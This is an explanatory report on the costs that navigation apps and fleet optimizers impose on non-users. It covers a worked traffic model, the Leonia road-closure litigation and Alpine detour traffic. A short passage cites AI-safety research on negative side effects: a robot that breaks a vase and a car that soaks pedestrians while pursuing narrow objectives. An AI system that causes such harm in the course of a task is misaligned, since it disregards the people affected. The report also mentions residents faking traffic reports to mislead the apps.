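# Costs that route and fleet optimizers impose on third parties

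## What an externality is and how a route or fleet optimizer produces one

Route and fleet optimizers are programs that decide which routes vehicles take, which jobs they do and when they run. Drivers use them in navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze. Ride-hailing companies use them to match cars with passengers, parcel companies to put a van's stops in order, and school districts to plan bus routes and timetables. They save their users and operators time, fuel and money. They also change how much traffic passes people's homes, and often those people neither use nor operate the software.

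Every optimizer has an objective function, which is the quantity it minimizes or maximizes, such as travel time or cost per delivery. Most also have constraints, which are conditions that any answer must meet regardless of their effect on the objective. For example, a tall truck cannot pass under a low bridge, and every parcel needs a stop. A cost that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints does not affect the answer. A program that minimizes travel time treats two equally fast routes as equal even if one runs past a school, and it would pick the school route if it were one second faster.

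Economists call what happens at the school an externality. *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) defines an externality as a cost or benefit that comes from one person's decision and falls on another who had no say in it. Factory smoke is the usual example of a cost. Education is an example of a benefit, since educated people commit less crime and their neighbors gain from that. Congestion is also an externality. A driver who takes a crowded freeway to save a minute or two delays everyone behind by perhaps a few seconds each, and over a long line of cars those seconds add up to far more than the driver saved. Factory smoke would stop being an externality if the factory had to compensate each neighbor for it, because the owners would then count the harm among their own costs.

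### Who counts as a third party

A third party is anyone an optimizer affects who is not its operator, its customer or a worker under its direction. Designers easily overlook these people. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner et al., 2025) describes a classroom exercise about a navigation app, in which students asked to list the stakeholders often name only the people who interact with the app. The paper also lists public authorities, who want the app to fit their transport policies, and local residents, who want quiet, safe and unpolluted surroundings.

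Some people are harder to classify than the resident. Other drivers on the same road are third parties if they do not use the software, while those who do are customers and at least get something in return. Bellenguez and colleagues point out that the same person can be both at different times, so it makes more sense to classify roles than people. A driver who takes a shortcut today may also pay taxes in a town that has to repair its roads after other people's shortcuts.

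Whether harm to workers counts as an externality is disputed. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) defines externalities broadly to include harm to users, non-users and the environment, and lists the low wages of Uber drivers among the harms. There is a good argument for this, since a driver who takes orders from an app may have little more say over it than a passer-by. But the driver, unlike a pedestrian, has a relationship with the company and can bargain, sue or quit, however weak those options are in practice. The narrower definition separates drivers from pedestrians because the remedies differ. If a courier speeds to meet a deadline and hits a pedestrian at a crossing, labor law may help the courier but does little for the pedestrian.

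Customers' families fall between customers and third parties. A parent who has to rearrange a working day around a new school bus timetable does not ride the bus and did not choose the software, but the family does receive the service. Such a parent is best treated as a customer for the bus ride and as a third party for the disruption to the working day.

### Two roads and 3,000 cars

A small example shows how an optimizer creates costs and benefits for outsiders. Suppose 3,000 cars an hour have to get past a village. The highway takes 15 + x/200 minutes when x cars an hour use it. The village street takes 20 + y/100 minutes when y cars an hour use it. The street is slower when empty, and each extra car adds twice as much time there as on the highway.

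At first only locals know the street, so all 3,000 cars stay on the highway and the trip takes 30 minutes. The street, meanwhile, would take 20. An app that offers every driver the fastest route will start sending cars through the village. Each one shortens the trip on the highway a little and lengthens it on the street, and the diversion stops when the two times are equal:

15 + (3,000 − y)/200 = 20 + y/100

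The solution is y ≈ 667, and everyone's trip now takes about 26.7 minutes. Traffic engineers call this a user equilibrium, meaning no driver can save time by switching routes on their own. Not every driver has to use the app to reach it, since 667 cars are only 22 percent of the traffic. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) describes a simulation in which travel times evened out once around 17 percent of drivers used routing apps, as traffic moved off the freeway onto arterial roads with lights and stop signs.

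Up to this point the app has saved time for its users and for some third parties. A highway driver without the app also saves 3.3 minutes, but a villager who drives the length of the street loses 6.7 minutes.

The equilibrium is still not the best that drivers could do as a group. The system optimum is the traffic pattern with the lowest total cost, counting only drivers' time for now. Boyles and colleagues show that the two problems have identical constraints and differ only in the objective function. They explain that a driver joining a road feels the travel time but not the delay to everyone else there, which equals the number of cars on the road multiplied by the time that one more car adds. At the user equilibrium, this delay is 11.7 minutes on the highway (2,333 cars × 1/200) and 6.7 minutes on the street (667 × 1/100). Moving one more car from the highway to the village street therefore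 makes almost no difference to its driver but saves the others about 5 minutes in total. The total cost keeps falling until about 833 cars an hour use the street.

A planner who cared about total delay would send more cars through the village, though many people would expect the opposite. With straight-line travel times like these, moving some cars from the equilibrium onto the road that is slower when empty always reduces total driving time. Both roads take 26.7 minutes at equilibrium, so the road that is faster when empty must be more congested, and each car there delays other drivers more. The textbook by Boyles and colleagues has an example that works the same way. Thirty travelers choose between a road that always takes 50 minutes and one that takes 45 minutes plus one minute for each car on it. Left to themselves, 25 take the first road and 5 the second, and everyone needs 50 minutes.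 The average is lowest, at 49.8 minutes, when half of those 5 move to the first road.

The gain is small in both examples. In the village it is about half a percent of total driving time. The ratio of total time at the user equilibrium to total time at the system optimum is called the "price of anarchy", and when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, it cannot exceed 4/3 on any network. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, note that this limit is reached in a network known as the Braess paradox, where a new road makes the trip longer for everybody once all drivers use it in their own interest. Boyles and colleagues, citing studies of Istanbul and Chicago, put the typical difference in real cities at a few percent, though flows on particular streets can differ by more.

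If a fleet operator owned all 3,000 cars and minimized their total driving time, it would account for the delay its cars cause each other and send 833 an hour through the village. With independent drivers using an app, 667 an hour would take that route. A single operator removes the externality among its own vehicles but, in this case, makes things worse for the people on the street.

### Adding the residents

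So far nobody has counted the residents. Let c stand for the harm that each passing car does to them through noise, fumes and danger, in units of driver minutes. Total cost per hour, with y cars on the street, is then

90,000 − 25y + 3y²/200 + cy

The first three terms are the drivers' time and the last is the harm to residents. The total is lowest at y = 100(25 − c)/3, or at zero once c reaches 25. The best flow on the street is 667 if c is 5 minutes and 500 if c is 10. Closing the street to through traffic (vehicles that use it only to pass between places outside the neighborhood) is best only if each car does at least 25 minutes' worth of harm.

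| Cars per hour on the street | Highway trip (min) | Street trip (min) | Average per driver (min) | When this division arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 20.0 (empty) | 30.0 | Nobody knows the street, or the village closes it; best if c ≥ 25 |
| 500 | 27.5 | 25.0 | 27.1 | Lowest total cost if c = 10 |
| 667 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | User equilibrium; also lowest total cost if c = 5 |
| 833 | 25.8 | 28.3 | 26.5 | Lowest total time for drivers (c = 0) |

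Delay to other drivers and harm to residents are therefore separate externalities, and they can call for opposite corrections. An authority that can toll either road and cares only about drivers' time should set the highway toll above the street toll by the equivalent of 2.5 minutes, which pushes cars into the village. If it also counts harm to residents and c is 10, it should set the street toll above the highway toll by the same amount. At c = 5 the two errors cancel, and the app's ordinary behavior is already the best available. Knowing that an app "reduces congestion" is therefore not enough to tell whether it puts too many or too few cars on a given street.

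In the example, closing the street costs society more than doing nothing if c is below 15. If c is between 15 and 25, closing it is better than doing nothing, but partially reducing traffic would be better still. These results depend on c, which nobody can measure directly. A village with a school on its main street could reasonably estimate c very differently from one with a few warehouses there.

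### A formal definition

Kulynych and colleagues give a more general version of the same idea. They start from a well-meaning provider who wants to run a business and also do right by society. Let θ stand for the settings of the system, B for its true social benefit, and B̂ for the social benefit as the provider has specified it. The provider first sets aside any settings that could be improved on one count, business or social benefit, at no cost to the other. From what remains, the provider picks the settings with the highest B̂, which the paper calls θ*. A provider who knew the true B would have picked other settings, θ°. The system produces an externality when

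ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

is not zero, and a negative externality when it is below zero. Put in words, the externality is the gap in true social benefit between the system as specified and the system that the provider would have chosen with the right specification.

In the village, suppose each car on the street does residents harm equivalent to 10 minutes, and a provider trying to maximize social benefit counts only drivers' time. The provider picks 833 cars an hour on the street, where drivers' time plus the harm to residents totals about 87,917 minutes. The total is lowest at 500 cars, where it is 86,250 minutes, or 1,667 less for every hour of traffic. The ordinary app, which only equalizes travel times, exceeds that minimum by 417 minutes, so it does better here than a provider that pursues social benefit but leaves out the harm to residents.

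Kulynych and colleagues find that, for a broad class of benefit functions, the gap grows roughly with the square of the error. If the true harm per car were 20 minutes instead of 10, the gap in the village would be four times as large.

The formula departs from ordinary usage in one respect. At 500 cars an hour the gap is zero, yet residents still bear 5,000 minutes' worth of uncompensated harm each hour, which is an externality on the textbook definition. The formula measures how much better society as a whole could do, but it does not determine who should bear the cost that remains. Kulynych and colleagues are themselves wary of the idea that a single function can capture everything people need or reflect how much power each of them has.

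### Why a cost goes missing

A cost can be absent from an objective function because the designer did not know about it, could not measure it or had no reason to count it.

The most innocent explanation is that a provider understands its users well but knows almost nothing about anyone else. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, add that such effects are hard to foresee and that software is often used in settings unlike those where its makers tested it. They mention self-driving cars in Boston that halted for seagulls standing in the road. The developers had instructed the cars not to hit obstacles but had not realized that edging forward would scare the birds off. They later added that knowledge, which solved the problem.

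Measurement is harder to fix. Navigation apps get much of their traffic data from their users' phones, which record how fast cars move but not how much noise reaches nearby bedrooms. Even delay to other drivers, which is measured in minutes, takes a lot of computation to attribute to a particular vehicle. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) calculates this delay by rerunning each day's simulated traffic with one self-driving car removed, which is impossible with real traffic. With about 414 such cars and 10,000 simulated days, the full method needs over four million extra runs.

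Companies also have no reason to include some costs that they know about and could estimate. Kulynych and colleagues expect the gap to be larger in these cases than when the provider merely lacks information, because some providers benefit from leaving costs with other people. They also doubt that Waze could afford to account for the peculiarities of every street even if it knew them all.

One way to tell these causes apart is to see what happens after someone complains. A designer who did not know about the cost can change the software. One who could not measure it needs data, or at least a rough estimate. If the designer had no reason to count it, a complaint changes little until a law, a charge or bad publicity provides one. In practice the causes overlap. A company with nothing to gain from counting noise also has nothing to gain from measuring it, so it can truthfully keep saying that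 it does not know.

AI safety researchers study a closely related problem, which they call "negative side effects". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its way. A designer who writes an objective about one task implicitly expresses indifference to everything else in the room. The paper treats avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car that minimizes travel time, so it doesn't slow down for a puddle and soaks the pedestrians beside it.

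Not every side effect is an externality, because a side effect can fall on the system's owner, as when a robot vacuum cleaner smears dirt across its owner's floor, while an externality by definition falls on someone else. Saisubramanian and colleagues also focus on effects discovered only after a system is in use, which largely excludes costs that an operator has known about for years. More recent work examines the side effects of AI agents that use software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly looked for these effects when testing agents and less when training them.

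### Price, limit, barrier and changed objective

There are four main ways to correct an externality on the road. A price charges each driver for the cost to others. The standard version is the Pigouvian toll, which *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) sets equal to the flow on a road multiplied by the delay that a little more traffic adds. A limit caps the number of vehicles or bans some of them at certain places or hours. A physical barrier, such as a gate, a speed bump or a one-way layout, makes the street slower or impassable. A changed objective adds the missing cost to the optimizer's calculation.

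All of these have drawbacks. Carissimo and colleagues report that reviews of road pricing find its benefits exceed its costs, mostly because people drive less; it is much less clear that better route choices contribute. They also raise concerns about fairness, since a charge hardly affects wealthy drivers. Bellenguez and colleagues warn that bans and barriers complicate residents' own trips and may push traffic into the next neighborhood. Kulynych and colleagues are more hopeful about action from outside the company, and propose tools that affected people can use to counter an optimizer themselves.

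Changing the objective is attractive because it addresses the problem at its source, and a simulation by Psarou and colleagues offers some evidence of how well it works. They modeled traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt, with 40 percent of vehicles self-driving. When those cars minimized only their own travel times, everyone else's trips became 1.7 percent longer than before the self-driving cars arrived. When the cars also gave a small weight to delay for others, the increase fell to 1.1 percent, and their own trips became very slightly shorter. Doubling that weight improved the result for human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points, while results worsened by 1.3 points for the self-driving cars and 0.5 points for traffic as a whole.

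However, the only outside cost in that experiment was delay to other road users. In the village, the same change of objective would send another 167 cars an hour down the street. Adding pollution to the calculation does not necessarily help the residents either. *Modeling the Travel Time-Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice* (2026) presents a method for New York City that cuts the traveler's own exposure to traffic pollution by about 42 percent but makes trips take about 28 percent longer.

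## Navigation apps and the streets of Leonia, New Jersey

Leonia is a borough of about 9,000 people in northern New Jersey, a mile west of the George Washington Bridge to New York City. In January 2018 it closed about 60 side streets to outside drivers at rush hour because bridge traffic was filling them. Local officials blamed navigation apps such as Waze. A judge struck down the closures seven months later. Court opinions describe the dispute in detail, but there is much less good evidence about the traffic.

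### How live rerouting works

Early navigation systems relied on maps that changed only with each new release, and their suggested routes stayed the same between releases. Jane Macfarlane, who directs a smart cities research center at the University of California, Berkeley, described how this changed in *Your navigation app is making traffic unmanageable*, a 2019 article in IEEE Spectrum. Once navigation moved to smartphones, providers began collecting speeds and locations from every user who agreed to share them. At first they used this as historical data to estimate realistic speeds on each road at different times of day. As the records grew and mobile networks improved, they began supplying traffic information almost in real time. The estimates were quite accurate for the apps with the most drivers in a region.

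A navigation app stores the road network as junctions joined by road segments. It uses the phones moving along a segment to estimate the speed of traffic there, then divides the segment's length by that speed to get its current travel time. The app adds up these times along the possible routes and recommends the one with the lowest total. It repeats the calculation when new speeds arrive, and may suggest a different route in the middle of a trip. A half-mile segment takes one minute at 30 mph and three minutes at 10 mph, so a slowdown on a highway can make the side streets next to it the faster route within minutes.

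A quiet residential street does well in this calculation because the few phones on it record free-flowing traffic, just as they would on a main road with spare capacity. But the street is quiet because planners meant it for the people who live there. Its travel time doesn't indicate how many more cars it could take, and rises only after the extra cars have arrived.

Some of the resulting delay does not appear in the route's travel time. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* quotes an example from Macfarlane's article, in which a small road with a stop sign crosses a larger one. Planners chose the stop sign because traffic on the larger road had plenty of gaps. When apps send more cars down the larger road, gaps become rare and the line at the stop sign backs up into neighboring streets. Drivers on the larger road still pass without waiting, so their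 route still looks fast.

Speed data also don't show how dangerous a street is. Fortune's *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes* (2018) reports that residents of Baxter Street, one of the steepest streets in Los Angeles, blamed the apps for extra traffic and a rise in crashes. Cars lost traction on the hill, and drivers could not see what was ahead. One resident said that Waze had refused to drop the street from its shortcuts because this would mean changing the app's algorithm in an odd way. This is only the resident's account, but it is consistent with a program that has no way to take such dangers into account.

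### The shortcut to the bridge

The highways I-95 and I-80 lead through northern New Jersey toward the George Washington Bridge, which carries more than 40 million one-way trips a year. When Waze detects heavy traffic on these highways, it suggests that drivers take local roads instead, as SSTI's *When Waze clogs the streets, can communities close them to outsiders?* (2018) explains. Some of those roads run through Leonia.

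WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018) says Leonia had been a popular detour "for decades". The police chief, Thomas Rowe, said apps had made the traffic much worse in recent years by steering thousands of cars a day into the borough. Rowe had 18 officers, and said a department of more than 100 would have handled the problem differently.

The detours caused jams that kept residents from leaving their driveways, according to New Jersey 101.5's *Rush-hour shortcut through little NJ town could cost you big*. Residents also complained of speeding. One morning before the closures, emergency construction caused a 90-minute backup at the bridge, and cars, buses and trucks left I-95 for the local streets. A resident told CBS New York, in *Leonia Takes Aim At Out-Of-Town Drivers Trying To Avoid GWB Traffic*, that she would wait for the traffic to ease before taking her children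 to day care. The borough also worried that police, firefighters and ambulances would arrive late.

### Closing the streets

The council adopted its first closure ordinance in December 2017 and began applying it on January 22, 2018. Drivers could no longer use the listed side streets during the morning and evening rush unless they lived in Leonia or had a destination there. The main roads stayed open. The borough sent residents about 4,000 yellow tags to hang from their mirrors. Violators faced a $200 fine or up to 15 days in jail.

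Leonia also had the closures entered in the apps. Rowe told VINnews that Waze had been "extremely helpful" and had changed its map to show them. A routing program treats a segment closed to through traffic as if it took infinitely long to drive, so the apps stopped recommending the shortcut.

Officers told ABC7 New York that they had started writing $200 tickets and that congestion had eased immediately. But the borough's attorney later said that Leonia had never enforced the ordinance, according to News 12 New Jersey's *Judge rules Leonia's local road restriction is invalid*. If so, any improvement must have come from the signs and the updated maps.

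The closures also affected third parties. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018) reported that shops and restaurants complained of losing out-of-town customers, and that within a month the borough was replacing its signs with friendlier ones. People in neighboring Englewood objected to losing their usual routes. Judah Zeigler, Leonia's mayor, admitted that the borough had notified nearby police departments but not the mayors, according to The Press Group's *Controversial move to ban bridge traffic draws rebuke*. Several people also raised the possibility of racial bias in police stops, and Zeigler told them to file complaints with the state attorney general.

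Other towns were still interested in restricting commuter traffic. CBS New York's *Weehawken Joins Leonia In Closing Its Side Streets To Commuters* reported that Weehawken, which has a similar problem with Lincoln Tunnel traffic, banned non-residents from turning right onto a well-known shortcut between 3 and 7 p.m.

### The lawsuit and the replacement rules

Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer from nearby Edgewater who drove through Leonia every workday, sued the borough on January 30, 2018. She argued that the closures infringed her access to public roads and the public's freedom of travel, according to *Road Closures and Lawsuits* (Brasuell, 2018). In March the state attorney general, Gurbir Grewal, told Leonia that its ordinances were invalid and it should stop enforcing them. Grewal later said that the borough had agreed to stop, but Zeigler disputed the legal advice and had no plans to remove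 the signs, ABC7 New York reported. The state Department of Transportation joined the case in June.

On August 30 Judge Peter Bariso ruled for the department, on much narrower grounds than Rosa's. New Jersey law requires the state transportation commissioner to approve any local traffic rule that has an impact on a state road. A state regulation defines "impact" to include any rule that applies at an intersection with a state highway or within 500 feet of one. Leonia had closed every side street along one side of Grand Avenue, a state road, without the commissioner's approval. The judge denied Rosa's motion and did not decide whether the closures violated a right to travel.

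The judge ordered Leonia to take down its signs and to notify Waze and other navigation companies that the streets were open, CBS New York reported. The borough attorney expected to send the companies a letter with a copy of the court order.

Leonia asked the judge to reconsider, or at least to suspend the ruling while it fixed the defects. Bariso (2018), in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, refused both requests in October. He reasoned that residents simply had to leave for work or school "a few minutes earlier" and had lived with heavy traffic for years. He also found that drivers passing through Leonia would lose more from a suspension than residents would gain. The legal test for a suspension requires irreparable harm, and Leonia had presented no evidence of any. An economist would still count those few minutes as a harm, and would want to know how many people lost them and how often.

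By then the borough had passed new ordinances. One restricted about 32 streets located away from Grand Avenue, and Leonia believed this one needed no state approval. Another restricted about 23 streets, including those that met the state road. Both applied daily from 6 to 10 a.m. and from 4 to 9 p.m., and exempted residents, people traveling to or from a place in Leonia, and anyone else who could show a need for access.

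The commissioner rejected Leonia's ordinances without examining the evidence, relying on a 1955 attorney general's opinion that towns had no power to create "no through" streets. In March 2020, the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17*. It held that the commissioner had to review Leonia's documents and judge whether the rules served safety and the flow of traffic. The court expressed no view on whether they did.

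In October 2020 the commissioner rejected the ordinances again, this time after a full review. She found that they would create more traffic problems and hazards, that the borough's engineer had not certified them, and that the department's traffic counts did not support them. Leonia was still relying on a traffic report from 1998 and had turned down the department's alternative proposals. The same court upheld the decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (April 2022).

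Leonia's streets therefore remain open to through traffic. In a November 2025 report to residents, *Mayor Bill Ziegler's Leonia Status Report*, the current mayor still mentions bridge traffic, especially on weekends. He hopes some drivers will stop at new electric-car chargers and spend money in local shops. The borough also plans to seek money from the Port Authority, which runs the bridge, and to coordinate its traffic measures with neighboring towns. A payment would be a kind of compensation for the externality, though it would come from the bridge's operator rather than the drivers or the app companies.

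### Turn restrictions, one-way streets and false reports

Fremont, in the San Francisco Bay Area, restricted turns instead of closing whole streets. Butler Eagle's *Town beset by high traffic from apps closes off streets* mentions Fremont alongside Leonia. A turn restriction stops the app from using one turn at one junction, which can be enough to eliminate a shortcut. If the restriction applies to everyone, the city needn't issue tags or decide who counts as a resident, but residents must also take the longer way. There is little evidence on how long Fremont's restrictions kept traffic away.

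Newtown, Connecticut, studied its traffic for about a year and then made a small street called Hall Lane one-way. Communications of the ACM reported that the change had eliminated app traffic there without noticeably affecting neighboring small streets. Making a street one-way is one of the simplest such measures, and it requires no cooperation from the app company beyond an accurate map.

Around 2014, according to Macfarlane, some residents tried to deceive the software by reporting accidents on their own streets that had not happened. *Why traffic apps make congestion worse* (Sanders, 2018) describes residents putting up fake detour signs as well. A false report is unlikely to work for long because the next few app users to drive down the street at normal speed provide evidence against it. Residents would have to keep filing new reports. Security researchers have shown how to create fake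 phones that imitate slow traffic. These would be harder to detect because they corrupt the speed data itself.

Leonia's original closures lasted from January to August 2018 and seem to have worked well as long as the apps displayed them. They were legally vulnerable because they singled out drivers by where they lived and where they were going. Residents who want a more durable measure can ask for speed bumps or narrower streets, which slow all drivers and so raise the travel time that the app calculates. Kelcie Ralph, a planning researcher at Rutgers University, suggested this for Leonia, according to the Bloustein School's *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018). Ralph wanted to make the streets so slow that drivers would be better off waiting for the bridge.

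### Calculating which streets to slow down

Kulynych and colleagues worked out how a town could do this with the fewest changes. Their calculation is an example of a "protective optimization technology", their term for a tool that lets people affected by an optimizer change its inputs so that the solution it finds best harms them less. Such a tool does not need the company's cooperation. Uber drivers apply the same principle when they all switch off the app at once to create an apparent shortage and raise fares.

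In general form, this is one optimization problem inside another. In the inner problem, the optimizer takes the inputs it receives and chooses the settings that best meet its objective. In the outer problem, the residents look for cheap changes to those inputs that will lead to a good outcome, so they have to anticipate how the optimizer will respond.

For Leonia, the inputs are the travel times on the town's streets. Let t* be the time that the highway takes between two points on either side of town. Waze's actual routing method is secret, so the paper assumes that Waze sends drivers through town whenever any route there takes less than t*. The town can slow some segments by a fixed percentage, and it has to solve this problem:

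minimize Σ c(s) · μ(s), so that every route through town takes at least t*

Here μ(s) is 1 if the town slows segment s and 0 otherwise, and c(s) is the cost of slowing it. Mathematicians call this problem "shortest-path network interdiction", and standard software can solve it exactly.

Blocking only the best shortcut through a town sends drivers to the second-best one. Suppose the highway takes 5 minutes and two routes through the town take 4 and 4.5 minutes. If the town slows only the first route, drivers will move to the second. But if both routes end on the same street, which takes 1.5 minutes to drive, increasing the travel time on that street by 75 percent adds about 1.1 minutes to each route. Both then take more than 5 minutes, so the town needs to change only one street.

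The paper applies this to a map of Leonia with 251 junctions and 661 segments, using estimated speeds and intersection delays. Driving through town normally takes 4 minutes, so Waze starts routing drivers through it when the average highway speed falls below about 31 mph. If Leonia can make selected segments take 25 percent longer to drive, it can keep Waze traffic out until the highway slows to 26 mph. If it can make them take 75 percent longer, the threshold falls to 19 mph.

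The results for two other places are similar. In Lieusaint, a French town that also had trouble with Waze, the largest increases lower the threshold from 16 mph to less than 10 mph. For Fremont, whose map has more than 19,000 segments, the software found a set of streets to slow that would lengthen an 8.5-minute route to about 15 minutes.

The paper uses the length of each segment, rather than a dollar amount, as the cost of changing it, on the grounds that changes to longer roads affect a town more. A real town would have to use its own cost figures for speed bumps, traffic lights or new road layouts, and the best set of streets to change might then be different.

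The paper estimates the harm to residents by comparing the average travel time between every pair of points in town before and after the changes. When highway traffic is slower, the slowdowns needed to keep drivers out of town delay residents much more, and people in Lieusaint lose more time than people in Leonia. The average gives every pair of points equal weight, regardless of how many people travel between them. It also leaves out that speed bumps slow residents at all hours, while the closures exempted residents and applied only at rush hour. Speed bumps also slow the ambulances that Leonia was worried about.

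Two other limits matter more. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that drivers kept out of one town will probably go through another, which would move the harm there. They also point out that if highway traffic comes to a halt, driving through the town will be faster no matter what it does to its streets. The method would therefore help Leonia least on its worst days, such as the morning of the 90-minute backup.

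The model is also stricter than necessary, because it counts the plan as a success only if Waze sends no vehicles through town. In the earlier example of two roads and a village, keeping every car out was best only if each one did a great deal of harm. A town that would accept some through traffic could slow fewer streets and spare its residents some of the delay, but to represent this option, the model would have to include how travel times change as cars arrive.

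### What the app companies answer

The companies reply that public roads are open to everyone and that apps did not create the traffic. A Waze spokesperson told KALW (2017) that the app's purpose was to "spread cars out across the grid and alleviate traffic".

The law mostly supports the companies on the first point, at least in New Jersey, where the courts left Leonia unable to reserve its streets. The second point is true but incomplete. Waze did not make anyone drive to Manhattan, and people were cutting through Leonia decades before the app existed.

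Apps can change how many drivers know about a shortcut. Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) explains that in the past, a few people knew the back roads, while most drivers stayed on freeways and main roads. Alexandre Bayen, a traffic researcher at Berkeley, told KALW that apps can spread traffic out at first, but the benefit fades as more drivers follow them. KALW found one place where Waze directed drivers off a main road and then back onto it, creating a bottleneck where they rejoined.

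Geography Education's *Mapping apps may make traffic worse* (2018) reports that Bayen was sure apps made traffic worse on local roads, but said nobody had yet managed to analyze their effect on an entire traffic basin. Citywide experiments came later. Even if apps saved the region a lot of time overall, that would not settle Leonia's complaint, because most of the people who save time don't live on the shortcut.

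### How much of the traffic came from apps

Most of the evidence from Leonia is anecdotal. Accounts of blocked driveways and speeding cars are good evidence that residents had a problem, but they cannot show how much of it was new or what caused it.

The figures from officials are not much better. Zeigler told CBS New York that 4,000 vehicles heading for the bridge used Fort Lee Road on a normal day, and 12,000 when there was a problem on the highways or the bridge. Rowe said more than 2,000 a day passed through the whole borough, about half of Zeigler's normal-day figure for one road. They may have been counting different things. Zeigler was also comparing normal days with bad days, and drivers had apps on both. To show the effect of the apps, he would have needed counts from similarly bad days before people used them.

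The commissioner acknowledged that Leonia had complicated traffic patterns at peak hours, but concluded from the state's own counts that drivers leaving the highways and cutting through local streets to the bridge were not the cause. This is the only official finding on the question, and it goes against the borough. It deserves some weight because the department had traffic engineers and the appeals court found its reasons adequate. However, the department was also Leonia's opponent in court, and the court's opinion includes neither the counts nor the method used to separate through traffic from local trips. Daily Voice reported that Grewal, the state's own attorney general, had told a hearing in 2018 that the problem was "a byproduct of Google Maps and Waze".

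Estimating the apps' share of the added traffic would require knowing how much side-street traffic grew after apps became common, how much of that growth was through traffic, and how many of the through drivers would have stayed on the highway without an app. A town can measure through traffic by matching license plates at its entrances and exits. Only the app companies have the data for the last of these, and Macfarlane criticizes them for not sharing their data with city engineers. Leonia submitted three years of traffic counts to the state, but counts alone don't show whether drivers were following Waze or taking a shortcut they already knew.

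So the share is unknown, though it is probably above zero, given how the software works and how quickly congestion reportedly eased once the apps showed the streets as closed. That change was also the best opportunity to measure the effect. The apps stopped recommending the streets in January 2018, and in August a court ordered the borough to have them restored. Automatic counters on a few side streets, running from autumn 2017 to autumn 2018, would have measured traffic before and after both changes, instead of leaving the police department's impression as the evidence. They could not have separated the effect of the maps from that of the signs.

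## Holiday traffic in Alpine villages and European rules for navigation services

The motorways over the Brenner Pass in the Austrian province of Tyrol and through the Gotthard tunnel in the Swiss canton of Uri are two of the main routes across the Alps. Both back up on busy holiday weekends, and navigation apps then send drivers onto the older roads through the villages. The law has helped these villages more than it helped Leonia. Tyrol has banned through traffic from selected roads since 2019. Since January 2025, an EU regulation has required navigation services to include such bans if the authorities publish them digitally.

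### Queues in narrow valleys

The Gotthard tunnel carried almost 7.1 million vehicles in 2024, more than twice as many as in 1981, its first full year. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas, 2026) describes how its queues affect the villages. For safety reasons, the tunnel admits at most 1,000 vehicle units an hour in each direction. A truck counts as three units, so an hour with 100 trucks has room for only 700 cars. The other vehicles wait on the A2 motorway or leave it for the cantonal road, the only alternative in the upper valley. This road narrows south of Amsteg and runs through village centers, where detour traffic delays buses, deliveries and emergency vehicles. In February 2023, residents gave the canton a petition asking for protection, with more than 3,000 signatures.

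Drivers who leave the A2 and rejoin it closer to the Gotthard tunnel save time only by delaying other drivers, because the tunnel admits the same number of vehicles per hour whichever way they came. The villages get the noise and fumes with no overall saving in time. In the earlier example of a highway and a village street, by contrast, each car that took the street shortened the trip for drivers who stayed on the highway. Drivers who continue over the Gotthard Pass do relieve the tunnel, but they also go through the villages, and snow closes the pass for about half the year. In response, Uri has closed ramps at key motorway entrances, which makes it harder to rejoin ahead of the queue, and lowered speeds on the A2.

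Residents in Tyrol complained of noise, fumes and traffic jams, according to the South Tyrolean news site Stol.it. A speaker in the Austrian Parliament (2026) said navigation devices and phone apps contribute to the problem by directing drivers who don't know the area onto unsuitable local roads. The speaker also called blocked villages a safety problem.

Something similar happened in the Italian mountains in October 2024, when drivers followed Google Maps around highway queues and got stuck in long jams in the villages. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues mention this briefly in *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*. Their own simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome seem to show the opposite, with traffic shifting toward highways and major arterial roads as more drivers used navigation services. In Florence, the share of carbon dioxide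 emitted on those roads rose from about 18 percent when nobody used a service to 36 percent when everyone did.

The two findings are compatible because the simulations used routes recommended for typical traffic, without live information about jams. An app can keep drivers on the main road on most days and still send large numbers of them through a village when that road is blocked.

### Estimating what residents breathe

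Traffic counts don't show how much pollution reaches people's homes. Zeiter and colleagues estimated this for six villages in Uri by linking four calculations.

The researchers began with a traffic simulation that moves each vehicle second by second. An earlier simulation of the whole corridor supplied the through traffic for two days in 2024. Saturday, July 20 had some of the heaviest southbound traffic among the days examined, and Wednesday, November 20 had some of the lightest of the year. They added random trips by local residents, which the corridor data largely left out. A second model then estimated each vehicle's emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles from its speed and acceleration.

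The next calculation spread these pollutants through a three-dimensional grid of air. Without wind, which the main version leaves out, the concentration C at each point changes according to

∂C/∂t = Dₓ ∂²C/∂x² + Dᵧ ∂²C/∂y² + ∂/∂z (K(z) ∂C/∂z) − λ(C − C₀) + S

Here S is the exhaust that vehicles add at that point. The terms with Dₓ and Dᵧ describe sideways mixing, and the term with K(z) describes vertical mixing, which depends on height. C₀ is the background level that would exist without the simulated traffic. The term with λ applies only to fine particles and removes part of the excess over that level to account for particles that settle on the ground.

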